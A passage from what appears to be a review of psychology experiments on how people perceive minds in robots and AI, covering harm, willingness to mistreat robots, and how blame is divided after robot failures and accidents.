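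The experiments don't show which of these explanations is right. Other evidence on the role of reflection is mixed. People attribute more mind when a second task takes up their attention, which fits the idea that reflection normally holds back the automatic reaction. But when Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues showed people videos of a human and a robot being mistreated, viewers reported as much empathy for the robot as for the human, while brain scans showed a stronger response to the human in an area linked to emotional distress. In that case, people were more sympathetic to the robot in their considered answers than in their immediate reactions. Wieringa and colleagues suggest testing the role of reflection directly by hurrying some readers of the George story and asking others to think it over.

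The results could also arise without any denial. Some people attribute more of every capacity to machines than others do, so ratings of pain and mind will be correlated whatever Richardson does. If harm raises only the pain rating, its total effect on mind is zero. The indirect effect through pain is still positive because pain and mind are correlated, so the direct effect must be negative by the same amount. The actual results are very close to this. Stronger evidence of denial would be a fall in George's overall mind rating, like the one for Sharon, or an experiment that changed perceived pain independently of harm.

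The same caution applies to a similar result on how much people like a robot. In *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots*, Grundke, Stein and Appel (2023) had 559 people read about a robot with or without a mind and watch a video in which it was or was not physically harmed. The researchers expected harm to make people like the robot more by arousing empathy, but they also found that harm had a negative effect that empathy did not explain.

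### Wounds, tasers and flowers

Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, used pictures so that participants didn't have to imagine the injury, as readers of a written story do. They also varied the injury separately from the intentions of the person nearby. Each of their 253 participants saw one computer-generated face, either human or robotic, with the same neutral expression. Half of the faces had a burn on one side. In every picture, a hand either pointed a taser at the face or held out a flower to it.

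People rated faces with a burn higher for pain and for mind, which here meant mostly experience. For the robot, the burn raised the pain rating by 0.58 points out of 7 when the hand held a taser and by 0.52 when it held a flower. It raised the mind rating by only 0.28 and 0.16, respectively. As in the George replications, harm seems to affect perceived pain more than other aspects of perceived mind.

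Participants also rated the human face higher for mind when it was burned, by 0.23 points with the taser and 1.32 with the flower. This appears to conflict with the Sharon experiment, in which harm reduced the mind people saw in a human. But participants gave the unharmed human face only about 4.1 out of 7 for mind, so they may have been rating a drawing more than a person. Küster and Swiderska point out that George had little room to lose mind on the original scale and Sharon had little room to gain it. That could have hidden a fall for George or a rise for Sharon, but it would not by itself produce the differences Ward and colleagues found.

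Much of the average increase in perceived mind comes from one group, the people who saw a burned human face with a flower. There was no significant difference between the burn's effect on humans and on robots, but with about 32 people per picture, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. The experiment is therefore better evidence that wounds raise perceived mind in general than that they raise it in robots.

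Whether the hand held a taser or a flower had no significant effect on perceived mind. This could still fit dyadic completion, since a kind act also needs a recipient, and Küster and Swiderska accept that either gesture might be enough to make people perceive a mind. They could not test this because every picture included the hand. But the burn raised mind ratings even when the hand held a flower. A simpler explanation may be that an injured face makes people think of pain whether or not they see a wrongdoer. Empathy accounted for about as much of the burn's effect on perceived mind as perceived pain did.

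The flower reduced dehumanization, which was measured with items about treating the face as an object or as a means to an end. For the robot, the average fell from about 5.1 with the taser to about 4.1 with the flower. But people who agree with such items may be describing how the person holding the taser behaves rather than what they themselves think of the robot.

### Whether a perceived mind protects a robot

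If the link between experience and reluctance to harm in the 2007 survey is causal, raising a robot's perceived experience should make people treat it better. *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* (Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa, 2017) tested this with a kind act. The 129 participants, recruited through acquaintances, read about HK-12, a humanlike housework robot that belongs to a relative and has broken down. In each version, the reader or the relative either repairs the robot with a screwdriver or just moves it to the next room.

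Participants who imagined repairing HK-12 themselves rated it as more capable of pleasure than those who imagined moving it. They also gave it more moral rights and were more reluctant to throw it away while it still worked. A mediation analysis was consistent with the pleasure ratings explaining the effect of the repair on both attitudes. These effects did not appear when the relative did the repair.

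The difference between the two repairs helps to rule out the explanation that people see more mind in a robot simply because it works again. But people may also value something more after putting effort into it, which may make them reluctant to discard it and readier to attribute pleasant feelings to it. The effect on experience as a whole was weaker than the effect on pleasure and was not statistically significant. Tanibe and colleagues suggest that observers react less to kindness than to harm because people look for an intention more readily behind bad events than behind good ones. If so, that would explain why readers who only observed Richardson still responded to the stabbing.

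Repairing HK-12 made no difference to how reluctant people were to hit it with a bat. Nearly everyone was very reluctant, so the question was unlikely to detect an effect.

Other experiments measure behavior more directly. Wieringa and colleagues cite work by Darling, Nandy and Breazeal in which people hesitated longer before striking a bug-shaped robot with a hammer if they had first read a story about its preferences and past. However, a story can make a robot seem unique or valuable as well as suggest that it has a mind.

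A laboratory experiment with Vector, a palm-sized companion robot, distinguished people's opinions about mistreatment from their behavior. The 67 participants read either that Vector could think and feel or that it could not, and then spent ten minutes with it. They had to try several commands and actions, including calling it a bad robot, holding it in the air, and turning it upside down and shaking it. Those who had read that Vector could think and feel rated such treatment as more unacceptable, at 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.57 in the other group.

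The researchers then asked each participant to choose a review to display next to Vector at a public open day. Two of the four reviews were condescending, though they were as positive and informative as the others. People who believed that Vector had a mind were no less likely to choose a condescending review, and those who chose one tended to condemn mistreatment more than those who didn't. This could mean that people's principles have little influence on their behaviour, or that the choice of review was a poor measure of abuse. Participants might have picked a teasing review out of affection, and the instructions told them to shake Vector, so the experiment didn't measure whether they would hurt it of their own accord.

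Seeing a mind in a robot might not stop people from abusing it, because humiliating or frightening something makes sense only if it can notice. Nomura and colleagues interviewed children who had physically and verbally abused a humanoid robot in a shopping mall. Most said they saw it as humanlike, and about half thought it could perceive what was going on around it.

Shimoyama, Kume and colleagues (2026), in *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, studied a more unusual case, eating a robot. They built a small robot from gelatin, sugar and apple juice. It had thin arms and its eyes were drawn in edible ink. Air pumped into two chambers made it sway. In an online survey in which nobody ate the robot, 1,094 people in Japan watched how it was made and then saw two videos of it. In one, it gave a person calm, rational advice in a deep male voice. In the other, it made baby noises, seeming pleased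 by a waving hand, frightened by an expanding toy and sad when the person said goodbye.

The videos changed perceived mind as intended, with the adviser scoring much higher on agency and the baby much higher on experience. People were slightly more reluctant to eat the adviser than the baby, although the median was 5 out of 7 for both. This is the opposite of what we would expect if perceived experience protected a robot from harm. Guilt did not differ reliably, with a median of 4 for both.

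Shimoyama and colleagues report no significant relationship between perceived mind and either reluctance or guilt, but the test they describe compared the correlations for agency and experience with each other, not with zero. Agency and experience both correlated with reluctance at 0.09, and with guilt at 0.14 and 0.19 respectively. In a sample this large, these correlations are unlikely to be chance, but even the largest accounts for less than 4% of the variation in guilt. Disgust and unfamiliarity probably mattered more to whether people wanted to eat a talking jelly. In an earlier experiment where people did eat a gelatin robot, its movement could make them feel guilty, so a survey about imagined eating may also understate the reaction.

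## Blame when a robot fails or does harm

Gray and colleagues found a link between agency and deserved punishment. This predicts that the more agency people see in a robot, the more they will blame it when something goes wrong.

The prediction assumes that the robot caused the trouble. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) summarizes a model of blame by Malle and colleagues, in which people consider whether someone caused an event and whether they did so intentionally. If it was unintentional, people consider whether that person should and could have prevented it. Perceived agency could affect these judgments in opposite directions. A robot that seems able to plan also seems able to prevent an accident, but it may seem less likely to have made the mistake.

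### When the robot plainly caused the failure

Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), in *When robots appear to have a mind*, used the psychologist Weiner's account of how people judge each other's failures. People sympathize with a student who fails a test after working hard but blame one who went out partying, because the second student could have done otherwise. The researchers filmed NAO robots failing each of seven tasks in two ways. In one task, the robot either dropped a toy giraffe before reaching a box, which suggests a lack of ability, or gripped it properly and threw it away, which suggests a lack of effort.

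Sixty-three people each watched one of two sets of videos. Those who saw the robot apparently not trying rated its agency at 2.80 out of 5, compared with 2.12 in the other group. They also blamed it more (2.04 against 1.55) and were more disappointed in it. But they were no angrier and no more inclined to put the robot away or sell it, although Weiner's work on people suggests they would be.

Agency and blame correlated at 0.82, and the groups no longer differed in blame once the researchers held agency constant. This may be weaker support for the framework than it appears, because the agency questions covered the robot's control over the situation and its ability to make its own decisions. Anyone who agrees that the robot had control has already come close to blaming it, so part of the correlation may come from the wording. The robot that threw the toy was also more surprising, and the difference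 in blame also disappeared when the researchers held predictability constant.

The study can't show whether agency matters more than experience. Its experience questions covered beliefs, goals and intentions as well as desires and emotions, and the agency and experience scores correlated at 0.85.

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, avoided the problem of different behaviour by changing only the label. They wrote robot and machine versions of 24 short accident reports. In one report, either "an autonomous fabrication robot" or "a fabrication machine" is moving a metal rod that impales the shoulder of a worker repairing a conveyor belt. Each of the 145 participants read four reports about robots and four about machines, and rated the agency and blameworthiness of the robot or machine from 1 to 7.

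The robot label raised perceived agency by 0.27 points and blame by 0.29. A second experiment with 143 people found increases of 0.30 and 0.35. It also measured perceived experience, which was close to zero for both robots and machines and did not help predict blame. In both experiments, perceived agency accounted for about half of the extra blame in the mediation analysis. The rest might come from the word "autonomous", which implies that nobody was steering.

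These differences are small, and people rated agency after reading about the accident, so they may have attributed agency to the robot because they already blamed it. In the third experiment, which addressed this problem, 282 participants read about an armed humanoid robot with either more or less sophisticated sensors, navigation and independence from human oversight. They rated its agency before learning that it had fired its machine gun during a raid, in unclear circumstances, and fatally wounded a girl.

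The sophisticated robot scored higher on agency (4.24 against 3.15) and received more blame (3.53 against 2.95). It was also described as more independent of human oversight, but the commanding officer's blame score was about 5.0 in both versions, and the operator's did not change reliably (4.73 against 4.90). People apparently blamed the sophisticated robot more without blaming the humans less, and in both versions they blamed the humans much more than the robot.

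### A game in which the cause was unclear

Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, studied a failure that could be the fault of either the robot or the person judging it. Forty-eight Japanese participants in their twenties played a ten-round money game against three partners in random order: a woman introduced as another participant; Sota, a small robot that nodded, greeted them and promised to do its best; and a computer with a webcam, which neither moved nor spoke. The researchers told participants that the robot and the computer used artificial intelligence to make decisions based on the player's facial expressions.

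In each round, both players chose either "I want more" or "I will give it over to my partner." If one asked for more and the other gave way, the first gained 100 yen and the second 20. If both asked for more, each lost 10 yen, and if both gave way, neither gained anything. Participants believed that earlier players had earned 500 yen on average, a figure the researchers had made up.

Every partner asked for more six times and gave way four times, in random order, whatever the participant did. Someone who always asked for more would have earned 340 yen. Earning more than 500 yen required guessing all ten of the partner's moves correctly, which nobody did. The researchers had caused the disappointing result, but participants could blame only themselves or their partner.

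After each game, participants rated how much the partner had caused the low reward and how responsible the partner was for it, then rated themselves in the same way. Cause and responsibility can differ. If a car's brakes fail without warning, the driver may cause a crash for which the garage that skipped the brake check may be responsible. Kawai and colleagues subtracted each participant's self-rating from their rating of the partner, so a higher score means that the participant attributed more of the cause or responsibility to the partner.

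With the robot, participants mostly held themselves to account. They rated themselves higher than the robot both as the cause (4.67 against 3.42 out of 7) and as the one responsible (4.33 against 3.02). The correlations with perceived mind after the game were as follows:

| Partner | Agency and cause | Agency and responsibility | Experience and cause | Experience and responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
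| Human | −0.32 | −0.26 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Robot | −0.40 | −0.43 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Computer | −0.12 | −0.23 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

Only three of these correlations were statistically significant, all for the robot. People who saw more agency in the robot thought it had less to do with the low reward and was less responsible for it. This is the opposite of what the framework predicts. People who saw more experience in the robot held it more responsible.

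Kawai and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which agency affects responsibility through cause. On their account, participants thought a robot that could remember and plan was unlikely to have spoiled the game, so they looked for the cause in their own choices instead. Experience was linked to responsibility directly rather than through cause. The researchers suggest that people may have seen a robot with feelings as acting selfishly on purpose, or may have judged it more harshly because it made them uneasy.

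### How far to trust the game result

With 48 people, the correlation of −0.40 could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to −0.1. The differences between the robot's correlations and the computer's are small enough to be chance. All four have the same sign for both machines, and the computer's correlation between experience and responsibility (0.28) only just misses significance. An earlier study by the same team, using the same game, found that higher agency went with less causal attribution for all three kinds of partner.

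The direction of influence is also uncertain. Participants rated each partner's mind before and after the game, and only the later ratings of the robot were related to judgments of cause and responsibility. If seeing agency in a robot leads people to excuse it, the earlier ratings should have predicted those judgments at least a little. Perhaps participants who decided they had played badly concluded that the robot must have played well.

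The result for experience is also harder to interpret because morality grouped with the experience items in this sample. The experience score therefore partly measures whether people thought the robot could tell right from wrong, which is an obvious reason to hold it responsible.

The stakes in Kawai and colleagues' study were a few hundred yen, and they expect people to blame the robot more for a more serious loss. Evidence from military scenarios is mixed. In Dawtry and Callan's study, blame for an armed robot stayed below the midpoint of the scale even after the robot killed a girl. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports an experiment in the US, Japan and Germany in which the average responsibility attributed to AI-driven systems was above the midpoint.

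Kawai and colleagues also warn that Japanese people tend to blame themselves for failures. But English speakers did something similar in a series of studies by Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. In the last study, 601 people read about a two-member team at a bank that had caused discrimination in lending, then divided 100 points of responsibility between the members. Nothing indicated which member was at fault. Participants who imagined being on the team gave themselves 55.6 points if their teammate was an AI system and 45.3 if it was a person. When the team member was instead someone called Jo, participants gave Jo 64.1 points with an AI teammate and 55.1 with a human one.

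### Why agency can raise blame and lower it

The results of the accident experiments and the game are compatible, because participants had different questions to answer. Readers who learn that a robot drove a metal rod into someone's shoulder know what caused the injury. They still have to judge whether the robot could have acted otherwise, and they are more likely to think so if it seems to have agency. In the game, participants first had to work out who had spoiled the result, and agency made the robot seem competent and so less likely to be at fault. The blame items in Dawtry and Callan's first two experiments included "caused this accident to happen", which would raise the blame score of a robot with any part in the accident.

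This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has tested it by presenting people with the same robot and the same failure and varying only whether the cause is clear. The studies also differ in other ways. Kawai and colleagues' participants were judging themselves as well as the robot, while the readers of the accident reports had no personal stake. Participants in the game also barely distinguished cause from responsibility, since the two scores correlated at 0.81 for the robot.

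Nyilasy and colleagues' results suggest that the difference between what a machine is capable of and what it is free to do also matters. In one of their studies, perceived autonomy accounted for the extra responsibility people assigned to the human. People saw the AI as working within limits set by others, which left the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled the decision. In the last study, people also saw less mind in the AI than in a human teammate (about 3.6 against 4.8 out of 7), but this did not predict how they divided responsibility.

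Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that mind perception does not explain the effect. Their four items covered telling right from wrong, understanding how others feel, remembering, and planning, which all belong to agency in the 2007 grouping. So they tested only the capability side of agency and did not test experience. The accident experiments used broader agency items, such as exercising self-control and influencing outcomes, which are closer to autonomy. This may be another reason agency predicted more blame in those experiments.

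Driving studies show a similar split. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* cites one study in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers had made errors, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

### Robots that attack people

A deliberate attack raises the question of whether doing wrong changes how much mind people see in the wrongdoer. According to moral typecasting theory, people see anyone who does significant good or harm as high in agency. Research on dehumanization suggests instead that people deny mental capacities to those who behave cruelly. Swiderska and Küster (2020), in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, tested the two predictions using a scenario with a robot and an elderly man who is about to fall.

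In the first experiment, 125 people read that a caregiver robot either attacked a man or failed to support him. They attributed less agency to the robot that attacked, but no less experience. In the second, 112 people saw a picture of the robot swinging a club, reaching out to help or doing nothing. Ratings of agency did not differ reliably. Ratings of experience averaged 2.67 out of 7 for the attacking robot, 3.39 for the helping robot and 2.42 for the robot that did nothing, so the picture of helping may have raised perceived mind, while the picture of the attack may not have lowered it.

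In the third experiment, 129 participants watched an animation in which a robot or a human either kicked the man in the back or ran to help him. Participants attributed about as much agency to the robot as to the human (4.35 against 4.50) but far less experience (2.91 against 5.32). These averages combine attackers and helpers. Attackers were rated lower than helpers on both dimensions, and the gap was not reliably different for robots and humans. People therefore seem to attribute roughly as much agency to a robot wrongdoer as to a human one, but much less experience.

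Swiderska and Küster read the lower ratings as dehumanization, but at least part of the drop in agency has a more ordinary explanation. Their scale included understanding others and understanding right from wrong, and someone who has just watched a robot kick an old man has reason to doubt that it understands either. The third experiment also had no neutral version, so it can't separate the effect of cruelty from that of kindness.

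Participants judged the kick equally wrong whether a robot or a human delivered it. They did not rate blame, so we don't know whether they would have blamed the robot less because of its lower agency. They thought the man suffered slightly less alongside the robot than alongside the human (5.68 against 6.09). Swiderska and Küster speculate that this is the harm-made mind in reverse, where harm to the victim seems less serious because the wrongdoer seems to have less of a mind.

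### Self-driving cars, chatbots and the role of feeling

These experiments used one or two machines at a time. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 people in the US rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, each from a picture and a short description. The AI systems included ChatGPT, the companion chatbot Replika, the mental health chatbot Wysa, Alexa, Siri, the humanoid robot Sophia, the robot puppy Jennie, a Roomba and a Tesla Full Self-Driving car. The other entities included a plate, a rock, animals, a corporation and an adult human.

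Besides agency and experience, participants rated each entity's moral agency by judging how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. On a scale from 0 to 100, the Roomba scored 23.2, about the same as a crab, and ChatGPT scored about as high as a cat. The Tesla scored 54.6, the highest of the AI systems and close to a chimpanzee. An adult human scored 94.3.

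Agency does not explain this ranking well. Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, scored highest of the AIs on agency but third from last on moral agency, above only the Roomba and the chess program AlphaZero. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people were thinking of the damage each system could do, since a car can kill someone and a mental health chatbot can harm a vulnerable user.

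Among the AI systems, each extra point of agency was associated with 0.28 more points of moral agency, and each extra point of experience with 0.26. The framework links moral agency mainly to agency, so experience should have mattered much less. In an analysis of all 26 entities, experience had a positive link with moral agency for AI (0.10) but no link for the other entities (−0.01). Agency was still the stronger predictor for AI in that analysis (0.36), so agency and experience were about equally important only in the AI-only analysis.

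Neither dimension accounts for much of the gap in moral agency between the Roomba and the Tesla. Average experience scores for the AI systems ranged only from 4.9 to 16.9. At 0.26 points of moral agency per point of experience, even the full 12-point range would account for only about 3 points of the 31-point gap. Experience may help explain why some people hold an AI more responsible than others do, but it explains little of why people in general hold a car more responsible than a vacuum cleaner.

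Ladak and colleagues' explanation is that experience is the capacity people think AI lacks, so perceiving it in an AI makes more difference. People take for granted that an adult can feel, and judge an adult's responsibility by other things. People also rated corporations low on experience and very high on moral agency, so feeling can't be a general requirement for responsibility. Feeling may matter for a machine because, as Dawtry and Callan point out, blame seems pointless if the target can't feel remorse or suffer from punishment. Their own experiments found no such effect, but almost nobody thought an industrial robot could feel anything, so perceived experience hardly varied and an effect would have been hard to detect.

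*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports an even stronger link with experience. In the first of three studies, 180 people read about cases based on real incidents, such as photo software labelling Black people as gorillas, and divided responsibility between the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. The AI received 7.8% on average. Each extra point of perceived experience on a seven-point scale added about 4 percentage points to its share, compared with 1 for agency. Joo argues that an AI must seem able to understand people's feelings before people will treat it as understanding what it has done.

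Joo also tried to raise perceived mind directly, by giving the AI a name, hobbies and a personality. In the third study, this increased the AI's share of responsibility from 5.8% to 10.2% and reduced the company's from 29.5% to 23.2%, though both differences were only just significant on a one-sided test. The description raised both perceived agency and perceived experience, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused the extra blame.
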